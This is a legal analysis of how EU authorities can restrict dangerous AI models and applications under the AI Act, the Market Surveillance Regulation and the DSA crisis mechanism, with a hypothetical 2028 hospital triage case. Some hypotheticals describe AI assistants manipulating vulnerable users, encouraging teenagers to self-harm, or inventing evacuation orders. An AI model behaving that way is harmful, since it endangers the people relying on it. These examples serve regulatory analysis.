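An interim measure is a decision and therefore binding, but the Commission may not be able to fine a provider simply for disobeying it. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) lists failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 as a ground for a fine, but not failure to comply with an interim measure. The Commission could not have added this ground in the Procedural Regulation, for the same reason it cannot create daily penalties there, although Uuk had asked it to fill that gap.

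The Commission could instead fine the provider for the infringement that led to the order. Under Article 101, the amount depends partly on the infringement's gravity and duration, so a provider that ignored the order and continued the infringement would risk a larger fine. But the Commission would have to prove the infringement. If its initial assessment turned out to be wrong, it could not fine the provider on this ground, even if the provider had ignored the order for months.

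Another possible ground for a fine is the provider's duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3) of the AI Act. That duty concerns the Commission's powers under the Act, so the provider would reply that it doesn't cover Article 5(3), which belongs to a different regulation. A court would also be cautious about deriving a fine from a general duty to cooperate, because EU law requires penalties to have a clear legal basis.

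The simplest solution is for the Commission to accompany its order with a request under Article 93(1)(c) that has the same content and deadline. Refusing the request would then be an express ground for a fine. The Commission would also have to justify the measure as "necessary and appropriate" under Article 93, but the evidence would be much the same. Without such a request, a provider might face a smaller penalty for defying an order than for refusing a request.

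### Dangerous models whose providers have broken no rule

Article 5(3) allows the Commission to stop a dangerous model only if it also has at least preliminary evidence of an infringement. For a model with systemic risk, the danger will often be some evidence that the provider failed to assess or reduce the risk as Article 55 requires. But Article 55 does not require providers to guarantee safety. A provider may have followed the Code of Practice, run the best available tests and still missed a technique that outsiders discovered a month after release. If the provider then responded properly, the Commission would struggle to identify an infringement.

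The requirement also excludes several kinds of model almost entirely:

- **Models without systemic risk.** The Commission would first have to designate such a model as one with systemic risk and then find a breach of the duties that followed.
- **Models from before August 2025.** The Commission can rarely find their providers in breach before the extra time to comply ends in August 2027.
- **Models still in testing.** If the research exclusion applies, the provider cannot infringe the Act through the test. The Commission could try to block the model's release, but it would need an infringement that had already occurred, such as a failure to notify it that the model had reached the computation threshold.

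For such models, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93(1)(c). Interim measures are therefore best suited to cases where the provider has probably neglected its duties, but the Commission can also request withdrawal when a careful provider's model turns out to be dangerous.

### No known use by December 2026

There is no public record of an order under Article 5(3) up to early December 2026, including over the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

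An interim measure would have been difficult to justify in those cases. The attack on Hugging Face happened before the Procedural Regulation applied, and the Commission would have needed evidence of a continuing risk after 10 August. The lawyers' argument that the Act does not cover testing would have made even a prima facie finding of infringement open to dispute. Urgency also becomes harder to show over time. After several months of questions and answers with the companies, the Commission would need new evidence of danger to explain why it could no longer wait.

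## National authorities' powers over AI applications

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI applications whose providers did not develop the underlying model. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority can ban a dangerous application from its own country's market. The ban applies while the other Member States and the Commission consider whether it is justified. But the authority must first find a breach of the Act, which limits the use of this power until the duties for high-risk systems begin.

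### Evaluating the application

An authority must evaluate an AI system once it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, which supplies the definition of "risk", a product presents a risk if normal or reasonably foreseeable use could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A tool that transcribes doctors' notes can therefore make an occasional spelling mistake without presenting a risk, but it probably does present one if it regularly gets drug doses wrong.

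Any person or company that suspects a breach can complain to the authority under Article 85. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents under Article 73. They will have 15 days in most cases, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines are legally binding, unlike those in the Code of Practice for models.

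The evaluation covers all the Act's requirements that apply to the system and has no deadline under the Act. The authority can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. It can inspect premises without notice and obtain samples under a false identity. Member States may require their authorities to apply to a court before using some of these powers, so an inspection may take longer to arrange in one country than in another.

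### From an order to a national ban

If the authority finds a breach, it must "without undue delay" require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets the deadline, which may be no longer than 15 working days or any shorter period set by a product law for the sector. In an emergency, it could therefore give the operator a single day. Before making the order, it must normally give the operator at least ten working days to comment, with the same exception for urgent cases that applies to measures against models.

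"Operator" includes importers, distributors and deployers as well as providers. If a provider outside the EU ignores the authority, the authority can turn to the businesses or public bodies that use the system. An operator that receives an order must correct every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU.

If the operator does not take adequate action in time, the authority must take provisional measures. It can prohibit or restrict the system's supply or first use in its country, withdraw it from the national market, or recall it. The measures are provisional because the other Member States and the Commission can still object to them, but Article 79 does not suspend them in the meantime. An operator that wants to stop a ban sooner must use remedies under national law, usually by going to court.

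The authority must notify the Commission and the other Member States of its measures without undue delay. The notification identifies the system, the alleged breach, the risk, the measures and their duration, and the operator's arguments. The other authorities then report any measures of their own, any further information and any objections.

### How a national ban becomes EU-wide

The deadlines for objections and for a Commission ruling depend on whether the system breaks a prohibition in Article 5 of the Act, such as the new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images.

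| Step | Most breaches | Prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|
| Operator corrects the system | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Other authorities or the Commission object | Within 3 months of the notification | Within 30 days of the notification |
| Commission rules on a disputed measure | Within 6 months of the notification | Within 60 days of the notification |

If nobody objects in time, the Act treats the national measure as justified. Under Article 16(7) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, authorities in the other countries must then take the necessary measures on their own markets.

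If another authority objects to the measure, or the Commission thinks it breaks EU law, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the operator and the authority that imposed the measure, then decide whether it is justified. The Commission has six months from the original notification to decide, so an objection on the last day of the three-month objection period leaves it only three months. If the Commission upholds the measure, every Member State must restrict the system. If the Commission rejects it, the country that imposed it must lift it. The Act does not specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline, but the measure presumably stays in force in the first country.

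Authorities in other countries do not have to wait for this procedure to end. Under Article 11(9) of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, once one authority has decided that a product breaks the rules, the others must presume that it does unless their own investigation shows otherwise. A second authority could therefore rely on the first's findings and act within days. But if most authorities wait, a dangerous application could remain available elsewhere in the EU for months after the first ban.

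### Systems that comply with the Act

Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the operator to remove the risk. The authority must first consult the national body that protects the fundamental rights concerned. The article covers only high-risk systems, although its title, "Compliant AI systems which present a risk", is broader.

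Under Article 82, the authority sets the time limit, and the maximum of 15 working days does not apply. The Commission must review each measure, even if no country objects, but has no deadline for its decision. Article 82 does not expressly provide for a national ban if the operator refuses to act, but the authority can use Article 16(5) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which requires it to restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall a product if the risk persists.

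Article 82 is probably of little use until December 2027. The Article 6 rules that classify systems in the Annex III areas as high-risk do not apply before then, so a company could argue that none of these systems is yet legally "high-risk". Even afterwards, Article 82 will not cover an ordinary chatbot that complies with the Act but gives people dangerous dieting advice.

The Act allows providers to classify certain systems in the Annex III areas as not high-risk, for example those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Some providers may claim this exemption for systems that are high-risk. Under Article 80, the authority can check the claim and, if it is wrong, require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. If the provider does not take adequate corrective action, the authority can impose a national ban through the procedure in Article 79. A provider that misclassified its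 system to avoid the rules also faces a fine.

Article 83 covers formal breaches by high-risk systems, such as a missing safety mark or missing technical documentation. If the provider does not correct the breach, the authority can restrict or recall the system without having to show that it is dangerous. This could help an authority that suspects a danger but cannot yet prove it. A recall over paperwork alone would often be disproportionate, though nobody outside the company can check a system's safety without any technical documentation.

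### Acting on a serious risk

Article 74 of the AI Act applies the Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems, so "product" in that Regulation includes an AI system. This gives authorities a second basis for acting quickly. Article 19 of the Regulation requires them to have a product that presents a serious risk withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would eliminate the risk, or to prohibit its supply. A risk is serious if the likelihood and severity of the harm call for rapid intervention, even if the harm would not be immediate. Authorities can act under Article 19 without finding a breach.

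Article 19 is therefore the most promising basis for action against a dangerous application before the high-risk duties begin. Article 16 also allows action without a breach, but only if a product may compromise the health or safety of its "users". If a hospital's AI system endangers patients, the company could argue that the users are the staff who operate it. The definition of risk that applies to Article 19 avoids this problem because it covers "persons in general".

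A company could still object that the AI Act has displaced Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. That Regulation does not apply where another EU product law has more specific provisions with the same objective, and Articles 79 and 82 of the AI Act are such provisions. The company could add that the legislators deliberately limited Article 82 to high-risk systems. The authority could answer with good reason that the two laws can apply together, because Article 73(8) of the AI Act expressly refers to Article 19 when it requires authorities to act on incident reports. But Article 73(8) also concerns high-risk systems, so for other applications the question remains open until a court decides it.

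Once a provider reports a serious incident under Article 73, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures under Article 19. This is the shortest fixed deadline for a national authority to act on a dangerous AI system. The authority does not have to ban every reported system, since a ban would be inappropriate if the risk were minor or the provider had already fixed it.

Article 16 lists other measures an authority can require, including making a product inoperable, warning the people at risk and setting conditions for future sales. Warnings and conditions are allowed only if the product is dangerous in certain circumstances or to certain users, so an authority could not rely on a warning label for an application that was dangerous to everyone.

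If a measure under Article 19 has causes or effects beyond the country's borders, Article 20 requires the authority to notify the Commission immediately through Safety Gate (formerly RAPEX), the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. The authority must also report any voluntary measures companies have taken against a serious risk. An alert gives other authorities the details they need to look for the product and act, but it does not ban the product elsewhere.

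### Blocking a website or app

Many AI applications have no physical product to seize, and their providers may have no staff in the EU. Article 14(4)(k) of the Market Surveillance Regulation lets authorities act against the "online interface" through which people reach a product, such as a website or an app. They can do so only if the risk is serious and no other effective means would eliminate it.

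The authority first requires the removal of content about the product, or a clear warning to people who open the site or app. If nobody complies, it can require online service providers to restrict access. When people use an application through a website, blocking the site stops most of them from using it, at least at that address. The power was designed for online shops that sell dangerous goods, so it works better against web-based AI tools than against software already installed.

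### A hospital triage tool in 2028

Suppose a Finnish company sells German hospitals a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It builds the tool on a general-purpose model from an unrelated American developer. Emergency patient triage is a high-risk use under Annex III, and the company first sells the tool in January 2028, when the high-risk duties already apply. In February, an 82-year-old woman dies after the tool gives her heart attack a low priority.

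Assume that the tool is not a medical device and that no public holidays fall in the relevant periods. The German authority first requires the company to warn hospitals about older patients, as an urgent measure, and then follows the ordinary procedure:

| Date in 2028 | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 7 February | The company learns of the death and suspects the tool |
| Thursday 17 February | The company reports the death on the last permitted day |
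| Thursday 24 February | The authority orders the warning, on the last day for measures in response to the report |
| Monday 28 February | After an unusually quick evaluation, the authority finds that the company tested the tool on too few older women, and invites its comments |
| Monday 13 March | The minimum period for comments ends |
| Tuesday 14 March | The authority orders the company to correct the tool within 15 working days |
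| Tuesday 4 April | The time limit ends without an adequate correction |
| Wednesday 5 April | The authority bans the tool in Germany and notifies the Commission and the other countries |
| Wednesday 5 July | The period for objections ends |
| Thursday 5 October | If there was an objection, the Commission must have ruled by this date |

If the ban includes a recall, German hospitals must stop using the tool in April. The later dates matter only for whether the ban stands and whether the other countries must follow it. If the authority had considered the risk serious when it received the report, it could have banned the tool without a prior hearing by 24 February, almost six weeks earlier.

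Because the company is in Finland, the German authority can also ask its Finnish counterpart for help under Article 23 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. The Finnish authority must act without delay unless the request contains too little information, conflicts with EU product law or would substantially impair its own work.

If the company had put the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the AI Act would generally apply to it only after a significant change in its design, under Article 111(2). The company could therefore keep selling the unchanged tool to private hospitals without ever having to meet the high-risk requirements. Tools intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

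Many triage tools will also be medical devices, because software that helps diagnose or treat patients usually counts as one. Article 74(4) replaces the procedures in Articles 79 to 83 with those in the sector's own law if that law protects people equally well and has the same objective. The authority responsible for medical devices would then normally take the case, and the dates in the table could differ.

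### If the fault lies in the model

The German authority may find that the model itself tends to underestimate symptoms that older women describe. It can still ban the triage tool, but it has no power over the American developer's model. The Finnish company can rebuild its tool on a different model and offer it again once it has shown that the new version meets the requirements.

If a national authority cannot finish investigating an AI application because it lacks information about the underlying model, and it has made all appropriate efforts to get that information, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3). The AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority can take the application off the market during those 30 days if it already has enough evidence to do so.

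To have the model itself investigated or restricted, the authority must ask the Commission, under Article 88(2), to use its powers. The Commission need not agree and has no deadline for answering. The German evidence might persuade it to request information from the developer or evaluate the model, but a fault that affects one kind of patient in one kind of tool may not amount to a systemic risk.

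A different procedure applies if nurses use ChatGPT itself to rank patients. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT, so the authority would have to ask the Office to take the case under Article 75(2a). The authority must send the request through its country's single point of contact, which Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes as the central contact for the AI Office and other Member States' authorities. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

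### Which countries have working authorities

By late 2026, more than a year after the August 2025 deadline, about ten of the 27 Member States had clearly appointed the required authorities. This is an estimate, because published counts use different criteria and some conflict.

The Future of Life Institute reviewed all 27 EU member states in June 2026 and found that nine had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12, including France, Germany, Spain and Poland, had made only some of the appointments or had only announced or proposed them. The remaining six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had appointed neither authority.

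Germany has since joined the first group. Its implementing law took effect on 29 July and made the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) responsible for market surveillance, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Spain could arguably be included too, since it has a market surveillance authority and mainly lacks a notifying authority, which has no real role in a crisis.

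Denmark's place on the list is less certain. The Future of Life Institute cites a Danish law that named the authorities in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The law may have named authorities that were not yet able to carry out all their duties.

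Only five of the eight contact points that Marcelin found on the Commission's list in March were final. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still marked Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final adoption of their national decisions. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counted 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway on 1 September, and named only Bulgaria as the Member State with no defined structure. That total does not show how many countries have appointed an authority, because one country can have many. Ireland alone has 15, according to the Future of Life Institute. Cabas Arráiz also assigns a governance model to Austria and Belgium, which had not appointed any authority as of June.

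These figures don't measure whether an authority has enough people who can evaluate an AI system at short notice. Two thirds of the jurisdictions that Cabas Arráiz studied divide the work among existing regulators, such as those for finance, telecommunications and data protection. In the triage case, a health regulator would know how hospitals work but might have few staff who could test an AI system. A single central authority would more likely have staff who could test the system but know little about hospitals. Member States can call on the Commission's scientific panel for help, though they may have to pay for it.

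Failure to appoint an authority also weakens the EU-wide procedure. A country without one cannot start a case under Article 79 or object to another country's ban, which makes the ban more likely to become final. If it does, the country would have to restrict the application on its own market without an authority clearly responsible for doing so. Without a single point of contact, the country also has no channel for asking the AI Office to take a case under Article 75(2a). The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a country that fails to appoint an authority, but these usually take far longer than a crisis would allow.

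## The AI Office's powers over developers' own applications

The AI Office, rather than a national authority, usually supervises AI applications built by the developer of the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Since the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Office has had stronger powers over these applications than over the models themselves. It can issue binding orders, inspect offices and impose daily penalties on companies that disobey. Its main difficulty is that providers of ordinary chatbots have few duties under the AI Act, so a chatbot can be dangerous without its provider breaking any rule.

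### Which applications the AI Office supervises

The original AI Act let the AI Office supervise systems whose provider had also developed the model. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council made this power expressly exclusive and widened it. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same provider, or companies within the same "undertaking", developed both the system and its model. It alone also supervises any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

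In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies. If the term has the same meaning here, a group cannot change its supervisor by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the assistant. Czechia and Italy asked for a definition during the negotiations (Council of the EU, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026), but the final text does not contain one. A dispute could arise if a software company owns a large minority stake in a model developer and sells an assistant built on the developer's model.

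National authorities remain responsible for some systems even if one company developed both the system and the model:

- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic;
- systems that law enforcement or border authorities provide, and high-risk systems that financial institutions provide as part of their financial services;
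- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

These exceptions do not apply to AI within very large platforms and search engines. The exception for law enforcement covers only systems that the authorities themselves provide, so if a model developer sells its own analysis tool to the police, the AI Office supervises the developer.

The AI Office's exclusive power generally covers providers only. National authorities still supervise deployers, such as a hospital that uses ChatGPT, unless the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same undertaking.

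### The dispute over centralising supervision

The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. According to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, it carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments "technical in nature". The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justify central supervision on the grounds that the Commission is already responsible for models and that the applications built on them have a wide reach. For platforms, they add that the Commission already enforces the DSA against the same services.

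Several governments objected in their comments of February 2026. Germany accepted central supervision of very large platforms and of most systems from developers of models with systemic risk, but was sceptical of going further. It argued that the supervisor would depend on who had developed the model, regardless of how risky the system was. Austria wanted national authorities to keep responsibility for sensitive areas such as policing and migration, partly because it doubted that the AI Office was independent of politics. Estonia wanted to limit the Office to cross-border cases. Ireland wanted the Office to act on platforms only if the authority in the company's home country had not done so.

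The Commission had exempted only systems related to Annex I products and had left the details of the AI Office's powers to a later implementing act. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from 5 March, added further exemptions and wrote the powers into the Act itself. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that an earlier Council draft also let the Office choose whether to open proceedings on reasonable suspicion, instead of requiring it to do so. The final law does not include the limits that Estonia and Ireland wanted.

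Parliament at first resisted less than the governments had. Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* reported that Parliament's first draft made only minor amendments to a proposal that the governments had already severely restricted. The division of responsibilities was still a key point in the two institutions' negotiating positions, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and Parliament approved the whole package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*).

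Germany had a point, because two recruitment tools with the same flaw can now have different supervisors. But in a crisis, a single supervisor that already knows the model can probably act faster than 27 national authorities, especially because many countries have been slow to appoint theirs.

### Investigations and inspections

Under Article 75a, the AI Office can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the Act. It must then notify the company. It can also use its powers before opening an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint.

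The AI Office can ask a company for information by "simple request". The company may ignore the request, but it risks a fine if it answers falsely. The Office can also demand the information by a binding decision, which would be the obvious choice in an emergency. It can order a company to give access to a system, explain how it works and keep relevant data. An order to keep data could matter on the first day of a crisis, because companies often delete logs of users' conversations after a set period.

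During an inspection, officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help the officials and can call the police. Some countries require a judge's permission. The judge may check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

Officials can enter only premises in the EU. If an American developer has just a sales and legal office in Dublin, an inspection there may reveal little about how its assistant works. The AI Office can also inspect remotely, but it would then depend more on the company's cooperation.

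### Orders and commitments

The AI Office can stop an application most quickly by ordering corrective action, such as a withdrawal or recall, under Article 16(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation.

The slower way is a decision of non-compliance under Article 75c. The AI Office first sends the company preliminary findings, which explain the suspected breach and the measures the Office is considering. If the Office then confirms the breach, it orders the company to comply within a reasonable period and can impose a fine.

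The AI Office could probably use Article 16(3) to avoid the preliminary findings, even if a company objected. Recital 33 prevents the Office from relying on a more general power to escape the limits in the new articles, but it names the measures in Article 16(3) as an example of a power that the Office may still use.

Before either kind of order, the company has the same right to comment as a model provider, with the same exception for urgent cases.

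A company under investigation can also offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding under Article 75b. For instance, the developer of an assistant that manipulated vulnerable users might promise to close minors' accounts and submit to outside tests. These commitments can concern any duty under the Act, whereas those from model providers must reduce a systemic risk. If the company breaks its commitments, the AI Office can fine it or impose daily penalties until it complies.

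### What a daily penalty would cost

Article 75c(5) allows periodic penalty payments to make a company submit to an investigation, answer a binding request for information, obey an order or keep its commitments. The maximum for each day is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". The legislators almost certainly meant 5% of average daily turnover, but the phrase, which also appears in the DSA, could be read literally as 5% of annual turnover. At that rate, the payments would equal a company's entire annual turnover after 20 days.

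Suppose the AI Office orders Google to withdraw its Gemini assistant from the EU, and Google refuses. By Lawfare's figures, Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a yearly turnover of at least €300 billion, or about €822 million a day. If the AI Office may count the whole group's turnover, the maximum penalty would be about €41 million a day.

| Length of refusal | Total daily penalties |
|---|---|
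| 1 day | €41 million |
| 1 week | €288 million |
| 30 days | €1.2 billion |
| 219 days | €9 billion |

Maximum daily penalties take 219 days to add up to a fine of 3% of yearly turnover, whatever the company's size, so they are the smaller financial threat in the first weeks of a crisis. But they keep growing until the company complies, and the Act sets no limit on the total.

The pressure on a company to comply also depends on what it would lose by doing so. Gemini's EU sales are probably worth much less than 5% of Alphabet's turnover, so withdrawing the assistant would cost Google less than paying the penalties.

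A specialised developer, by contrast, might prefer paying the penalty to withdrawing its assistant. If it earned 20% of its turnover in the EU, all from the assistant, it would lose that share for as long as the withdrawal lasted, four times the maximum penalty.

The AI Office can impose both sanctions, because disobeying an order is also a ground for a fine of up to 3% of yearly turnover. The specialised developer would then save money by refusing only if the withdrawal lasted more than about ten weeks, compared with about eight under the fine alone. If the application also breaks one of the Act's prohibitions, the maximum fine for that breach is 7% of turnover, which makes refusal much less attractive.

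Unlike fines for non-compliance, daily penalties that enforce a corrective order do not require preliminary findings. In an urgent case, these penalties could start within days of a refusal, on a date the AI Office sets.

### Notifying national authorities and answering their requests

Before the AI Office restricts, withdraws or recalls an application, Article 75(1d) requires it to notify the market surveillance authority in each country where the measure will apply. An order for the whole EU could therefore mean notifying authorities in all 27 Member States. The Act sets no waiting period and gives the authorities no veto, so the AI Office could send the notices and issue the order on the same day.

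The national authorities gained some influence late in the negotiations. Under the draft of 5 March, the AI Office would have notified them of "the relevant decision" and could have chosen whether to consult them. Under the final text, it must notify them of its intention and consult them "where appropriate".

If a national authority has well-founded reasons to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act under Article 75(2a). Its request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions the company may have broken. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply without undue delay and within four months. If it declines, it must give reasons.

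The Office has four months just to announce whether it intends to use its powers, which is a long time in a crisis. Meanwhile, the authority cannot order the provider to do anything. It can still act against deployers, for example by ordering a hospital to stop using ChatGPT in a way that breaches the hospital's own duties, but it cannot give such orders to millions of private users, because they are not deployers.

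### Stopping the applications instead of the model

Many people use a model only through its developer's own applications. If the AI Office ordered OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT and its other applications from the EU, most private users would lose access to the model, even though it would legally remain on the market. The Commission could cut off these users' access without relying on its disputed powers over models, and could enforce the order with daily penalties.

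Programmers would probably still have plain API access, in which a customer's program sends text to the model and receives text back. Recital 97 of the AI Act lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, so this access is a way of supplying the model, not an AI system.

It is less clear whether newer services count as AI systems. Some developers now sell programmers access to complete agents, which run on the developers' computers and can search the web, run code and remember earlier tasks. These added components could make the service an AI system, because the recital mentions a user interface only as an example of what turns a model into a system. If so, the AI Office could order the developer to withdraw the agent service while leaving plain access to the model in place. No court has ruled on this distinction.

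This approach works best when the application's users are unlikely to seek out the same model elsewhere. If an assistant encourages teenagers to hurt themselves, withdrawing it would remove most of the danger, because few teenagers would switch to an API. Criminals who use the same model to attack hospitals could easily switch to the API or to another company's application built on the model, so the Commission would need to act against the model itself to stop them.

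A developer could also challenge the order for misuse of powers, a ground for annulment in EU law, if the Commission's real aim was to suppress the model. The AI Office would have to justify the order by a problem with the application.

### Dangerous chatbots that break no rule

If a chatbot gave users working instructions for a nerve agent, its provider might not have committed the breach that a decision of non-compliance under Article 75c requires. The provider must tell people that they are talking to an AI system and mark the content the chatbot generates, but neither duty concerns what its answers contain. Even if the provider had failed to mark some images, withdrawing the chatbot for that reason would be disproportionate.

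The Act's prohibitions help in some cases. One covers manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and might apply to a chatbot that pressures users into hurting themselves. Since 2 December 2026, another has covered systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Even if the provider never intended such use, it applies if the result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The Act does not similarly prohibit chatbots that help people build weapons or break into computers.

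The AI Office has also taken over the powers in Articles 79 and 82, because Article 75a gives it all the powers in that section of the Act. Austria warned in February that it was unclear how Article 79 would work for the AI Office, but the legislators did not adopt its proposed clarification. If member states objected to a ban by the AI Office, the Commission would be judging its own decision, because the AI Office is part of the Commission. The March draft provided for rules on national objections, but the final text does not, so the AI Office's orders probably take effect across the EU without a stage for such objections.

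Neither article applies to an ordinary chatbot that has not breached the rules, because Article 79 requires a breach and Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. Austria argued that a general-purpose system can never be high-risk, because the high-risk rules depend on a specific intended purpose. Even if that is correct, the AI Office could use Article 82 against specialised tools that a model developer builds itself, such as one for ranking job applicants.

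The Market Surveillance Regulation provides a better argument that the AI Office can act on a risk without a breach. Article 75a gives the Office the powers in Article 14(4) of that Regulation, including the power to make a company "eliminate the risk" from a product and to withdraw the product if the risk persists. This wording treats a risk as an alternative to a breach. A company could reply that Article 14(4) only lists powers and that other articles determine when an authority may use them. It could add that Article 75(1) makes the Office responsible for enforcing "obligations", so the Office has nothing to enforce if the company has met them all.

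The company could also point out that Article 75a does not mention Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which requires national authorities to act against serious risks even without a breach. If the legislators left it out deliberately, a national authority might be able to stop a start-up's dangerous chatbot while the AI Office could not stop ChatGPT for posing the same danger. Under Recital 33, however, the AI Office needs "all of the powers and responsibilities" of market surveillance authorities, which makes this unlikely. A court would probably let the AI Office act against a serious danger to the public, but this is not certain.

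If the court disagreed, the Commission would have to treat the danger as a problem with the model and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it under Article 93(1)(c). The Commission could not use daily penalties to enforce that request.

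## The Digital Services Act's crisis mechanism

Article 36 of the DSA lets the Commission act in a crisis without finding that anyone has broken the law. It could therefore help with a dangerous AI feature whose provider has met all its duties under the AI Act. But it applies only to very large online platforms and search engines, and it lets the company choose the measures. The Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these services in August 2026, although the mechanism will not bind OpenAI until around the new year.

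### What counts as a crisis

Under the DSA, a crisis exists when "extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat" to public health or public security, either across the whole EU or in a large part of it (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 36 DSA*). Recital 91 gives armed conflicts, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as examples (Hannes Snellman, *Recital DSA 91*). None involves AI, but the list is open. If AI agents shut down hospitals in several countries, that would very probably be a crisis. A rigged election or a financial crash would count only if it also threatened public security or health.

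The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, considers this definition too vague. Its analysis, *The DSA's crisis approach*, points out that the law has no criteria for when a threat begins, and that the recital even includes "emerging" conflicts. The recital is also looser than the article, since it covers circumstances that "can lead" to a serious threat, but the article prevails if the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that a new AI model's ability to help people make weapons is not in itself a crisis, and that something out of the ordinary must happen first.

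The Commission must also link the crisis to a particular service. Suppose heavy rain threatens dams in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Residents ask the AI assistant in a large social network what to do, and its answers include made-up evacuation orders, which the residents repost. The network now contributes to the danger, and Article 36 covers that contribution even though the assistant did not cause the flood.

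### From recommendation to decision

The Commission can start the mechanism only on a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which consists of the national Digital Services Coordinators, the authorities that supervise the DSA in each Member State. This Board is separate from the AI Board. Each country has one vote, and a simple majority is enough. Under Article 62, the Board must vote on such a recommendation within 48 hours of a request from its chair. The Commission chairs the Board but has no vote, so it can request a vote but cannot decide the outcome.

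With the recommendation, the Commission may adopt a decision that requires one or more companies to do any of the following:

- **Assess** whether and how their services contribute significantly to the threat, or are likely to.
- **Act** by finding and applying specific, effective and proportionate measures to prevent, eliminate or limit that contribution.
- **Report** to the Commission on the assessment and the measures, by a set date or at regular intervals.

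The Commission must show that these actions are strictly necessary, justified and proportionate, taking account of fundamental rights. It must also give the company a reasonable period to apply the measures. Article 36 sets no minimum for this period, and according to the recital, companies should act "within a very short time frame". In the flood example, the Board could vote on a Tuesday, the Commission could adopt its decision on Wednesday, and the network might have until Thursday to act.

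The Commission must notify the company and publish the decision without undue delay. It must also inform the Board and then report to it at least monthly on how the company is applying the measures. The Commission reports to the European Parliament and the Council every year after such a decision, and in any event three months after the crisis ends.

The required actions may last no longer than three months. On a further recommendation from the Board, the Commission can extend them by up to three more months, revoke the decision, or adjust it in light of experience. This most naturally means that the total cannot exceed six months, but Article 36 does not expressly rule out a second extension or a new decision about the same crisis, which could matter in a pandemic or a war.

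### Whether the Commission can have an AI feature switched off

A company may choose from measures that include those in Article 35(1), the DSA's ordinary list of ways to reduce risks. In the text published by the Council of the EU, this list includes adapting a service's "design, features or functioning" and its algorithmic systems. Switching off an AI assistant would fit either description, so the social network in the example could do it. But under Article 36(5), the company chooses the specific measures, and it might prefer to put a warning above the assistant's answers.

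If the warning does not work, the Commission can consult the Board and require the company to review its measures. The company still decides what to do after the review, and the DSA Observatory notes that it technically seems free to keep its measures unchanged. The Observatory expects the Commission to influence that decision anyway, through monitoring and dialogue.

The Commission's position is probably stronger than that. The decision obliges the company to apply effective measures, so a company that keeps a plainly useless warning is disobeying it. The Commission could reject the warning, then reject a filter that blocks only some of the false orders, until disabling the assistant was the only effective option. The company could answer that disabling it for residents of the flooded regions is enough. That would be a good proportionality argument, and the Commission would have little reason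 to insist on more.

The penalties for refusal are slow to take effect. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA, but only after formal proceedings. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to enforce interim measures, binding commitments and decisions of non-compliance, but Article 76 does not list crisis decisions among the uses of these penalties. If a company ignored a crisis decision, the Commission would have to adopt one of these other decisions before it could impose a daily penalty.

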